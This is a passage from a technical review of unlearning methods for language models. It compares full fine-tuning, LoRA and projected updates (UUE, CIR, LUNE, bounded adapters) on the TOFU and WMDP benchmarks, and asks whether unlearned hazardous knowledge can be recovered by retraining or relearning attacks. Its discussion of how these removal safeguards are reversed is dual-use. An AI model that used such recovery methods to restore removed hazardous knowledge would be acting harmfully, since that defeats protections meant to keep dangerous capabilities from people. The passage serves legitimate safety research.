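‖ΔU·N·H_R‖ ≤ √γ·‖ΔU·N‖

Suppose the benign activations are (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1). Their Gram matrix has 18 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the activations are large in the first coordinate and small in the second. With γ = 0.05, N keeps only the second coordinate. An allowed update of size 10 can then shift the benign outputs by at most √0.05 × 10, or about 2.2 in total. Without the projection, an update of the same size could shift them by as much as √18 × 10, or about 42.

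The guarantee weakens as the update grows, so UUE also penalises the size of E. A suitable threshold γ also depends on the amount of retain data, because each eigenvalue is a sum over tokens. Adding benign text pushes more directions above a fixed γ and leaves fewer for unlearning.

The same projection limits forgetting. On a hazardous activation h_F, the shift is ΔU·N·h_F. In the example, multiplying an activation of (4, 0) by N gives (0, 0), so no allowed update has any effect on it. An activation of (4, 1) becomes (0, 1), so only a large update would have much effect. If hazardous text uses the same directions as benign text, the projection that protects the benign text also blocks the updates that would remove the hazardous knowledge. Raising γ allows more forgetting, but only by admitting directions that benign text uses more.

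Within these limits, UUE pushes activations on the forget set away from the original answers. For each forget-set token, it finds a small change to the activation that makes the original answer more likely, and uses the opposite of the result as the target. If A_F holds the activations that favour the original answers, the method minimises

‖(U + E)·H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖²

over all updates that satisfy E = E·N. This has an exact solution that a computer can find by solving one system of linear equations per layer. The final objective has no retain loss, so the projector and the penalty on size provide all the protection.

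### Tests with the number of weights held constant

Wang and colleagues also tested a low-rank version, UUE-L, in which E is a product of two thin matrices and N. On Zephyr-7B, the full version has about 117 million trainable parameters across seven layers, while UUE-L at rank 32 has about 1.8 million. The full version lowered average accuracy on the hazardous questions to 35.4% and MMLU to 48.7%, and UUE-L lowered them to 34.5% and 49.3%. With the directions chosen in the same way, a 64-fold difference in trainable parameters barely changed either score.

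They then removed the projector from both versions on Phi-1.5B, a small language model. For UUE-L, this changed neither the rank nor the number of trainable parameters, but utility and accuracy on the retained authors fell substantially, and forgetting did not improve. This is strong evidence that the choice of weights matters more than their number, at least for invented authors. Removing the projector also removed the method's only use of benign data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of good directions from the effect of the information used to identify them.

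Further tests on Phi-1.5B varied the threshold and the position of the six adapted layers while the model forgot 1% of the TOFU authors. The first two score columns show how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 10–15, γ = 0.01 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 52.0 |
| Layers 10–15, γ = 0.001 | 33.2 | 92.3 | 52.1 |
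| Layers 10–15, γ = 0.1 | 31.5 | 90.8 | 50.4 |
| Layers 1–6, γ = 0.01 | 39.2 | 67.2 | 45.8 |
| Layers 18–23, γ = 0.01 | 65.5 | 92.0 | 51.7 |

Adapting early layers did far more damage than adapting middle layers, and adapting late layers caused far less forgetting. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes in early layers spread through all later layers. Because each row has the same number of adapted layers, this tests location better than comparing a few layers with the whole model. But the researchers kept the other settings fixed, and settings tuned for one group of layers may not suit another, as Adaptive RMU illustrates.

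### UUE compared with RMU

On the harder TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, UUE did better than RMU on every measure in this table. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, so its score in the first column shows what complete forgetting looks like.

| Model and method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B, RMU | 55.7 | 64.0 | 45.8 |
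| Phi-1.5B, UUE | 39.7 | 91.2 | 50.0 |
| Phi-1.5B, retrained | 42.9 | 91.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, RMU | 77.2 | 88.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, UUE | 48.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrained | 39.8 | 98.0 | 56.1 |

UUE didn't reproduce the behaviour of a retrained model. A statistical test still distinguished the two models on Llama-2-7B, with a p-value of about 4×10⁻⁸, and some of UUE's sample answers were incoherent. RMU may also have been poorly tuned, since on the easier 1% task it only lowered Phi-1.5B's score on the authors it was meant to forget from 95.3 to 90.3.

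On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, lower scores are better in the first two columns and 25% is chance.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 46.9 | 28.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, UUE | 31.6 | 22.9 | 59.0 |
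| Yi-34B, RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Yi-34B, UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

UUE looks better overall, except on cybersecurity with Zephyr-7B. But the RMU scores Wang and colleagues report are much worse than those Li and colleagues published, and Li and colleagues' RMU version of Zephyr-7B beats UUE on all three tests. Wang and colleagues focused on MMLU subjects close to the hazardous topics, which may explain some of the gap on MMLU but not why their RMU model forgot less than Li and colleagues' did.

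The Yi-34B comparison has a similar problem. RMU's cybersecurity and MMLU scores match the published ones, but its biology score is 51.2%, while Li and colleagues reported 30.7%. If the published score is right, RMU removed considerably more biology knowledge than UUE did, with almost the same MMLU accuracy. I would therefore credit UUE for its TOFU results but not treat it as an improvement on RMU for hazardous knowledge.

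UUE's results on Zephyr-7B are consistent with hazardous and benign knowledge sharing directions. Biology accuracy stayed 12 points above chance, and MMLU fell by 12 points. The forgotten TOFU authors are invented, so they may be easier to separate from general knowledge than virology is from biology. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of each hazardous activation survives multiplication by N, which would directly check whether the directions are shared.

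### Removing common directions from the update

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, look for the shared directions in the forget data itself. They found that training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, judged by the similarity of the two weight updates. Most of the activation behind such an update relates to capitals, countries and sentence structure, and very little is specific to France.

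Sondej and Yang also argue against masking individual weights. For one token, the update to a matrix is proportional to *g*·*a*ᵀ, where *a* is the incoming activation and *g* is the gradient at the matrix's output, so an unwanted component of *a* affects a whole column of the matrix and an unwanted component of *g* affects a whole row. In the Paris example, they used a third fact, about Rome, to guess which parts of the update would damage knowledge of Madrid. The remaining damage was 33% of the intended effect when they masked individual weights and 5% when they masked whole rows and columns. The test covered only one fact and a slice of one matrix, but it gives a reason to doubt that finer masks like GRAIL's are always more precise.

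CIR removes directions from a and g before multiplying them. It takes out the average activation and the 24 leading principal components, which are the directions in which activations on the forget set vary most. It does the same for the gradients with 36 components. The number needs little tuning, since results were similar anywhere between 12 and 48. If N is the projector that removes the common activation directions, the cleaned update is

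g·(N·a)ᵀ = (g·aᵀ)·N

This has the same form as UUE's restricted update, but CIR removes directions common across the forget set rather than directions common in benign text, on the assumption that whatever recurs in many hazardous sentences is too general to be what makes them hazardous.

This cleaning mattered more than the choice of layers. Sondej and Yang applied the circuit-breaker loss to five ranges of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, with no retain training and the rise in loss on general text capped at 0.5%. Without CIR, the choice of layers made little difference to accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions after further fine-tuning, which was between 55% and 57% for every range. With CIR removing the common directions, accuracy ranged from 43.7% for layers 6–12 to 52.9% for layers 18–24.

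The assumption behind CIR probably limits it to factual knowledge. Sondej and Yang point out that tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking may depend on representations common to many texts. CIR would then remove the directions that training needs to change.

### Retain data inside the restriction

Low-rank adapters can also start in directions chosen for the task. Wang and colleagues briefly describe two such methods. LoKU uses Fisher information to set an adapter's initial matrices. ReGLU sets them from the geometry of activations on the retain set, and adds a penalty that pushes the adapter's output away from the directions used for retained text. The penalty matters because ordinary training can turn the adapter from its starting point towards any direction that lowers the loss.

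Most of these methods need benign data to decide what to restrict, and several use it again during training.

| Method | Data used to choose the restriction | Retain loss as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer score | Forget and retain gradients | Yes, in some experiments |
| GRAIL | Forget and retain gradients | Yes |
| Learning with Unlearning | Forget and retain Fisher information | Yes, to repair damage |
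| UUE | Retain activations | No |
| CIR | Forget activations and gradients | Yes, though optional |

UUE comes closest to replacing the retain loss with a restriction, but it still depends on a retain set. CIR can choose its directions without a retain set, but it worked less well when Sondej and Yang left out retain training. These methods move some of the information about what to preserve from the loss into the constraint, but they do not show that freezing weights makes benign data unnecessary.

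A projector fixed in advance rules out the most harmful changes, however much they would reduce the forget loss. A retain loss instead competes with the forget loss throughout training, and the balance can be delicate. Vahedifar and colleagues found that a single weighted sum of the two was highly sensitive to its coefficient. In one of Sondej and Yang's circuit-breaker runs, the retain loss apparently began to reverse the unlearning partway through. Sondej and Yang also argue that it is better to prevent damage to a model, because repairing it takes much longer than causing it.

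But a constraint can protect only what its data covers. When Wang and colleagues built the projector from fewer Wikipedia passages, utility held steady until few passages remained, then fell. Forgetting hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the forget set would not have noticed that the projector no longer protected the model's other knowledge.

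## Whether restriction can replace a retain loss

Testing whether a restricted update can replace a retain loss requires comparing full and restricted updates, each with and without the retain loss. The RR and RMU papers don't include this comparison. If restriction is enough, the restricted run without a retain loss should keep about as much capability as the full-update run with one.

The runs being compared also have to forget equally well, because a run can lose less utility just by forgetting less. Suppose full fine-tuning and LoRA both lose 2 points of utility for every 10 points of forgetting. If the full run forgets 80 points and the LoRA run only 20, they lose 16 and 4 points of utility, even though LoRA preserves utility no better at the same level of forgetting.

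No published study seems to have compared all four combinations, with and without restriction and with and without a retain loss, at equal forgetting. Three unlearning papers cover part of this comparison. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of all four kinds. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no retain loss, and *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) always uses one. Refusal training without a retain loss, where LoRA did well, belongs in the same comparison.

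| Experiment | Full, no retain loss | Full, retain loss | Restricted, no retain loss | Restricted, retain loss | Similar effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training (Mou and colleagues) | Yes | | Yes | | On one of four models |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | | Yes | | Yes | No |
| Garg and colleagues, invented authors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
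| Garg and colleagues, memorised text | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

### Gradient ascent does not stop

Whether a model can keep its capabilities without a retain loss depends heavily on the forget loss. Gradient ascent is the hardest case. For a single token, the ordinary training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Gradient ascent raises this loss, which is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and has no upper bound.

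The gradient doesn't fade during gradient ascent either. The model converts a score for each possible token into a probability, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. In ordinary training p approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks to zero and learning tails off, but in gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the gradient approaches −1, its largest magnitude, when the model has already forgotten the answer.

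Garg and colleagues prove that if the loss of a simple feedforward network grows without limit, so do its scores. In that case, either the final layer's weights grow without limit, or that layer's gradients do at some steps. They also prove that the instability extends to earlier layers.

LoRA doesn't prevent this, because it limits the rank of the update but not its size. It can even make the growth faster. For example, if the loss always rises with slope 1 in a single weight and the step size is 0.1, direct training adds 0.1 per step, or 5 after 50 steps. If the trainable part is instead a product a·b, with both numbers starting at 1, the gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a, so each step multiplies both by 1.1. After 50 steps the product is about 13,800. Optimisers that rescale each step slow this growth but don't stop it.

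In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm grew severely even with a retain loss. When they used Gradient Difference with rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5B, the norm reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps.

The table shows their results for forgetting 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. Overlap measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

| Run | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
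| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Full, no retain loss | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Full, retain loss | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| LoRA, no retain loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, retain loss | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| LoRA bounded by a sine, retain loss | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Without a retain loss, the model was useless whether training could change every weight or only the rank-4 adapters. Adding the retain loss recovered some utility in both cases. For gradient ascent, then, restricting the trainable parameters does not appear to replace a retain loss.

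The LoRA rows have some problems, though. The run without a retain loss used FILA, which sets the adapter's initial values from Fisher information. FILA also ended with zero utility when the researchers added a retain loss, so the initialisation may be part of the cause. The ordinary LoRA run with a retain loss oddly reproduced the forgotten authors better than the retained ones. Many of the baseline scores also come from earlier papers, whose settings may differ.

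The second experiment is a better comparison because the runs forgot roughly the same amount. Garg and colleagues report results for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, on forgetting passages that an attacker could extract from it. Lower scores are better for both extraction and perplexity on ordinary text.

| Run | Extraction | Reasoning | Dialogue | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
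| Before unlearning | 67.6 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Full, no retain loss | 1.9 | 49.7 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Full, retain loss | 2.2 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| LoRA, retain loss | 1.7 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| LoRA bounded by a sine, retain loss | 0.3 | 52.1 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

Here LoRA with a retain loss did worse on all three measures of capability than full fine-tuning with a retain loss. On reasoning and perplexity, it did worse even than full fine-tuning without one, so low-rank updates evidently don't inherently do less damage to capability.

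### Limiting the size of the update

Garg and colleagues fix the instability by passing every entry of the adapter's product through a bounded function φ, so that the trained matrix becomes

W' = W + φ(ABᵀ)

With φ = tanh, every entry stays between −1 and 1, so an entry of 50 becomes almost exactly 1. The function is nearly flat for entries that large, so the gradient reaching A and B also shrinks. The other choice, sin(ω·x), stays in the same range but oscillates at a rate set by ω. They apply the bound only to the MLP adapters because the weights and gradients grew much less in the attention layers.

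With the sine, gradient norms stayed between about 10 and 100, and the model kept its original utility on the TOFU task. With tanh, utility was 0.49. TOFU also compares the model statistically with the retrained model, and a high p-value is better. The p-value was 0.94 with the sine, 0.34 with tanh, and about 10⁻¹⁵ with ordinary LoRA.

Taking the sine of every entry of a low-rank matrix generally produces a high-rank matrix, and a larger ω raises the rank further. Forgetting improved as ω increased to about 100, while utility stayed level. The best-performing update therefore had few trainable parameters but was not low-rank, which suggests that its bounded size protected the model.

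It is unclear whether the small number of parameters contributed anything. Garg and colleagues rule out full fine-tuning on the grounds that applying φ to the original weights W would overwrite them. Keeping W fixed and applying φ only to a full-sized change, W + φ(ΔW), would avoid this, but they do not report that run.

Bounding the forget loss also helps. The inverted hinge loss removes the incentive to keep lowering p, the probability of the token being forgotten, indefinitely. With LoRA on GPT-Neo, this loss and gradient ascent both gave an extraction score of 1.7, but perplexity was 14.9 with the inverted hinge loss and 31.8 with gradient ascent. These runs and the ones with bounded adapters all kept a retain loss, so neither fix shows that a model can do without one.

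### Unlearning towards a replacement answer

LUNE trains rank-16 adapters without a retain loss, and it works much better than gradient ascent. Liu and colleagues pair each question about an unwanted fact with a false answer, for example that the capital of France is Lyon, and train the model to give that answer. The loss is the negative log probability of the false answer. It can't fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the model learns the replacement. The false answers are also ordinary English sentences, so training continues to reward fluent text. The shape of the loss and the fluent answers probably both help preserve some of the capability that a retain loss would otherwise protect.

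Liu and colleagues compared LUNE with full fine-tuning on four datasets, using seven-billion-parameter models. They also ran full fine-tuning and LoRA versions of Yao-Neg, an earlier method that likewise trains only on negative examples. Forgetting is the percentage of prompts on which the model no longer gives the unwanted answer, and utility is the percentage of its original performance that it keeps on unrelated tasks.

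| Dataset | Full → LUNE: forgetting | Full → LUNE: utility | Yao-Neg, full → LoRA: forgetting | Yao-Neg, full → LoRA: utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented family relations | 88.7 → 91.2 | 90.2 → 95.1 | 91.6 → 89.3 | 92.2 → 91.1 |
| Real-world facts | 85.1 → 88.5 | 89.4 → 93.7 | 85.0 → 83.7 | 89.5 → 88.6 |
| Private facts | 89.0 → 91.8 | 91.5 → 95.6 | 88.9 → 87.4 | 93.1 → 92.0 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | 86.4 → 89.0 | 89.9 → 94.4 | 85.7 → 84.2 | 91.2 → 90.3 |

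LUNE kept 4 to 5 points more utility than full fine-tuning and forgot slightly more of the unlearning target, so weaker unlearning can't explain its advantage. This is the best evidence that restriction helps preserve utility in unlearning without a retain loss.

The Yao-Neg columns suggest the opposite. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA lowered utility by about a point on every dataset and also reduced forgetting. Liu and colleagues kept the other settings the same, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it tends to need a different learning rate from full fine-tuning. Still, if a low-rank update were enough to protect utility, Yao-Neg should have benefited somewhat from the switch.

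LUNE also beat the LoRA version of Yao-Neg by 3.6 to 5.1 points of utility, scoring 95.1% against 91.1% on the family relations. Both methods use low-rank adapters, so something else caused this gap, which is about as large as the gap between LUNE and full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues credit the choice of matrices to adapt, the search over ranks, early stopping and more varied negative examples. The last explanation is puzzling because they also say they used the same procedure to construct negative examples for both methods.

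A separate test on the real-world facts varied the quality of the training examples and left the adapter unchanged. LUNE kept 93.7% of its utility when trained on clear contradictions, 91.0% with hedged statements ("Paris may not always be...") and 89.4% with irrelevant ones. Full fine-tuning also kept 89.4%, but with good examples. The poor examples also reduced LUNE's forgetting from 88.5% to 65.3%.

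Raising the rank from 2 to 16 generally improved both forgetting and utility, but the gains levelled off above 16. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the smallest sufficient rank should do the least damage.

LUNE also still needs benign examples to decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues made that decision by monitoring forgetting while allowing utility to drop by at most half a point, though the losses on the final tests were larger, at 4% to 6%. They list early stopping among the features designed for LUNE, so the full fine-tuning run may not have used it, and that alone could account for some of the gap.

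### When both runs have a retain loss

Zeng and colleagues report the largest difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA, but their experiment can't show that LoRA replaces a retain loss, because both runs used one. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that handles images and text, on profiles of 1,000 invented people, each with a photograph, personal details and a medical image of an eye. They then made it forget 5% of these people with IDK Tuning, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set and to answer correctly on a retain set. Their retain set was only as large as the forget set.

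The scores below measure word overlap with the expected answers, from 0 to 1. "Image" scores measure recall of personal details from a photograph, and "text" scores measure recall from a name. "Understanding" scores measure the ability to answer questions about the retained people that need no memory of them, such as whether someone is wearing earrings.

| Run | Forgotten: image | Forgotten: text | Retained: image | Retained: text | Understanding |
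| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning about the people | 0.243 | 0.392 | 0.245 | 0.400 | 0.397 |
| After learning, before unlearning | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.694 |
| IDK Tuning, full | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| IDK Tuning, LoRA | 0.554 | 0.546 | 0.618 | 0.725 | 0.620 |
| SMFA, full | 0.222 | 0.116 | 0.285 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| SMFA, LoRA | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.622 | 0.716 | 0.679 |

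Full fine-tuning left all the retained scores at about 0.1 or below, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 under LoRA. But the LoRA run forgot much less. If the target is the model that never learned about these people, LoRA moved only 28% of the way there on image questions and 56% on text questions. Full fine-tuning overshot the target, presumably because the model now answered nearly everything with "I don't know". If so, much of the damage was excess refusal, which word overlap can't distinguish from lost ability.

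Another run gives a rough idea of what LoRA does when forgetting is stronger. As the first stage of their own method, Zeng and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with almost the same loss, but with a pool of 1,000 different refusals. When the task was to forget 10% of the people, the model's scores on those people fell to 0.198 for images and 0.004 for text. It scored 0.357 for images and 0.492 for text on the retained people, and 0.530 on understanding. It therefore kept much less than the milder LoRA run in the table, but far more than full fine-tuning. LoRA probably helped, though by less than the original comparison suggests. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this run also differed from the full fine-tuning run in the number of people to forget, the amount of retain data and the variety of refusals.

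SMFA, Zeng and colleagues' complete method, uses the retain set again after unlearning. It fine-tunes the original model on the retain set alone and compares the resulting weight changes with those from unlearning. It resets a weight to its original value where the two changes have opposite signs and the unlearning change is much larger after adjusting for overall scale. With full fine-tuning, this raised the understanding score from 0.105 to 0.640, slightly above IDK Tuning with LoRA, and the model still forgot far more of the targeted information than in that LoRA run. However, recall of retained people from photographs was only 0.285. Retain data therefore restored much of the image understanding that full fine-tuning had almost eliminated, without any limit on the rank of the update.

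### Circuit breakers without retain data

There is less evidence for methods that act on activations. In an ablation of RR, removing the refusal examples from Llama-3's retain set lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7, even though LoRA was used throughout. The content of the retain set therefore still mattered when adapters were used. The average attack success rate also fell, from 2.5% to 0.6%, so the intervention became stronger, which may explain some of the lost capability. The ablation kept the retain loss and the rest of the retain set.

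No published run of RR or RMU in its original form seems to have used a retain coefficient of zero. The closest is Sondej and Yang's circuit-breaker experiment, which omits retain training but caps the loss on general text. Like the stopping rule in LUNE, this cap uses benign text to limit the damage, so the experiment doesn't show how far the damage would go without a limit. Saved checkpoints from early in an ordinary RR run could give a partial answer, because the retain coefficient starts near zero.

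Neither forget loss can fall below zero, so such a run wouldn't diverge as gradient ascent does. There is still reason to expect poor results, because the model would have no training signal for which features distinguish hazardous text from other text. Suppose hazardous text produces the activation (3, 1) and benign text produces (3, 0), so that only the second coordinate differs. If a rank-one switch c·u·wᵀ is trained from zero on hazardous text alone, w becomes a multiple of the hazardous activation. With w = (0.3, 0.1), w·h is 1 on hazardous text and 0.9 on benign text, so benign text is disrupted 90% as much as hazardous text.

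A retain loss would turn w towards (0, 1), which gives 1 on hazardous text and 0 on benign text. The updates with and without the retain loss both have rank one and the same number of trainable parameters, so the restriction allows the harmless update but doesn't select it. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and those for hazardous and benign text may have less in common than this example assumes, but a low rank still can't supply the missing information about benign text.

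### Forgetting and the shift in outputs

If rank and parameter count predict damage so poorly, some other quantity might do better. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the change in the model's outputs on the new task. They measure it with the KL divergence, which for one prompt is

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible output, p is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over all outputs. If the original model chose equally between two acceptable answers, moving to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving to 90/10 gives 0.51. Both models answer correctly every time, but one has moved much further from its starting point.

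The idea came from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Among versions with the same skill at the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged old abilities much less. Most unlearning studies don't compare methods at equal effect in this way.

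To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train many times. They trained it to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. They checked how well various measures predicted its loss of accuracy on clothing, using R², the share of variation a measure accounts for. KL divergence on the digits had an R² of 0.96. Three measures of the size of the weight change scored from 0.34 to 0.58, and two measures of the change in activations scored 0.52 and 0.55.

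They also tested the idea with an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than the correlation. Any even digit is an acceptable answer for an even image, so many labellings are correct. Supervised training on the correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The relationship is looser in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets (an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit), and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. In both papers, reinforcement learning changes outputs less and causes less forgetting, but the second paper's results give little reason to treat the divergence as a precise predictor.

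The claim in *RL's Razor* about the size of the weight change holds up reasonably well. It also agrees with Mou and colleagues' finding that LoRA could change the weights more than full fine-tuning and still preserve more capability. Shenfeld and colleagues could not measure how well sparsity or rank predicted forgetting, because neither varied across the updates. The updates had looked sparse only because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Every update also had full rank. A test with adapters of different ranks, matched on new-task accuracy, would fill that gap.

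Unlearning also differs from learning a new task because its purpose is to change outputs on the forget set by a large amount. If the original model gave "Paris" a probability near 1 when asked for the capital of France, the divergence on that question is roughly −log p, where p is the new probability of "Paris". Gradient ascent raises this quantity without limit, and it keeps rising long after the answer has become too rare for most users to see. If the pattern carries over to unlearning, which neither paper tests, a developer could avoid much of the damage by stopping once the answer is rare enough, whatever the rank of the update.

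## Whether restricted updates are easier to undo

If freezing weights makes unlearning shallow, full fine-tuning should do better on the same test of depth. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a suitable test. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, train the model to unlearn all of them, retrain it on some, and measure its accuracy on the others.

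Retraining on some of the facts gets the model to attempt the questions again, but it can't teach the held-out answers, because knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of an unrelated one. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises anyway, the knowledge was still in the weights. The split also addresses a problem raised in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model.

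### What survived unlearning

Deeb and Roger used four datasets: the years of major events, MMLU with different subjects in the two groups, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birthdays of invented people. They compared Gradient Difference, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on wrong answers.

According to Roger's summary of the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, even when the forget loss was strong enough to start destroying the model.

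One of the four results later changed. The birthday dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and after Deeb and Roger fixed this, retraining no longer recovered the unlearned birthdays. The model had learned those birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, while the other three datasets test knowledge from its original training. Unlearning can therefore remove some facts, but success with recently added facts is weak evidence that it can remove knowledge of hazardous biology.

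The results don't isolate the effect of freezing weights. RMU updates only some layers, and the earlier analysis of one RMU model found that much of the knowledge the model seemed to have lost was still intact. Roger's summary mentions no such limit for the other two methods, but it doesn't specify which weights they trained. The three methods also use different losses, so even a clear difference between their results would have had more than one possible cause.

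A reader of the summary objected that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a recognisable gap, and a little retraining might then be enough for the model to infer the rest. Roger replied that an attacker, or the model itself, could exploit such a gap too. That seems right, since the model still contains the information if someone can reconstruct the facts from the gap.

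Multiple-choice accuracy can exaggerate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40–47% of the recovered WMDP answers looked genuine when someone read them. The others contained contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of full and low-rank unlearning. It examines how unlearning changes activations in Llama-3.1-8B and which of those changes retraining reverses.

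Xiao and colleagues first ran the original model on the forget set and recorded the output of each MLP, a list of 4,096 numbers per token. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these outputs varied most, the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, held the vast majority of the variation. The many remaining directions are the minor components. Xiao and colleagues think the dominant components represent features that many hazardous texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the minor ones represent details specific to individual examples.

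For each component, they calculated its share of the total change during unlearning and the fraction of the component's own change that retraining reversed. Suppose an activation starts at (10, 1), where the first coordinate is a dominant component and the second a minor one. Unlearning moves it to (2, 0.9), so the dominant component accounts for 8 of the 8.1 units of change, or 99%. If retraining then moves the activation to (9.2, 0.91), it reverses 90% of the change in the dominant component and 10% of the change in the minor one.

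The real model behaved similarly. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little and recovered less.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a linear approximation of training, in which the recovered fraction after T steps is roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, and c is a constant. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a component with variance 100, it has reversed only about 2% along one with variance 1, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. Retraining examples also tend to push a dominant component in the same direction, while their effects on a minor component largely cancel.

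Xiao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, using four forget losses: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original value. For every loss and rank, most of the change was again in the dominant components, which also recovered the most. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern with all four losses, including RMU, which normally trains only three layers.

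This is good evidence that restriction is not the only reason unlearning is easy to reverse. If a low rank had forced unlearning into the easily reversed directions, full fine-tuning should have spread the change more widely, but it did not. The strongest directions in the incoming activations dominate the update with or without an adapter. Removing the limit on rank allows changes in the other directions but does little to encourage them.

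The LoRA experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of update are equally hard to undo. It compares the components with one another but doesn't report held-out accuracy for each rank. Two models could show the same pattern across components even if retraining restored 90% of the lost knowledge in one and 60% in the other.

### Relearning from benign data

Forgotten material can also return when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this on invented authors from TOFU. They unlearned the authors with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, then trained the models further on either other questions about the same authors or questions asking for the full names of different authors. Neither dataset gave the answers to the test questions, which asked for the forgotten authors' full names. A model that had never seen those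 authors produced none of the names after either kind of training, so any name that reappeared must have survived unlearning.

Names reappeared with all three methods, whether unlearning had changed every weight or only LoRA adapters. The questions about different authors brought back more names. Yoon and colleagues tuned full-weight and LoRA unlearning separately and present the results as plots, so the experiment can't establish which was more fragile. It does show that changing every weight did not prevent recovery.

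Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the forget set, not to the number of trainable weights. The set's questions and answers followed a few fixed templates, and unlearning suppressed the stock phrasing more than the names. When they reworded the questions in varied ways before applying gradient ascent, with no new restriction on the weights, the names stayed suppressed after 50 unlearning steps and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

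The model had learned the facts about these invented authors through fine-tuning, like the birthdays that Deeb and Roger could not recover. Recently learned facts are therefore not always easy to remove.

### Distance from the original model

A small update may be easier to undo because it leaves the model close to where it started. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, offers some support for this. It found that greater distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted more resistance to relearning. So did the lack of a linear connection between the two models, where a linear connection means that blends of their weights also work well.

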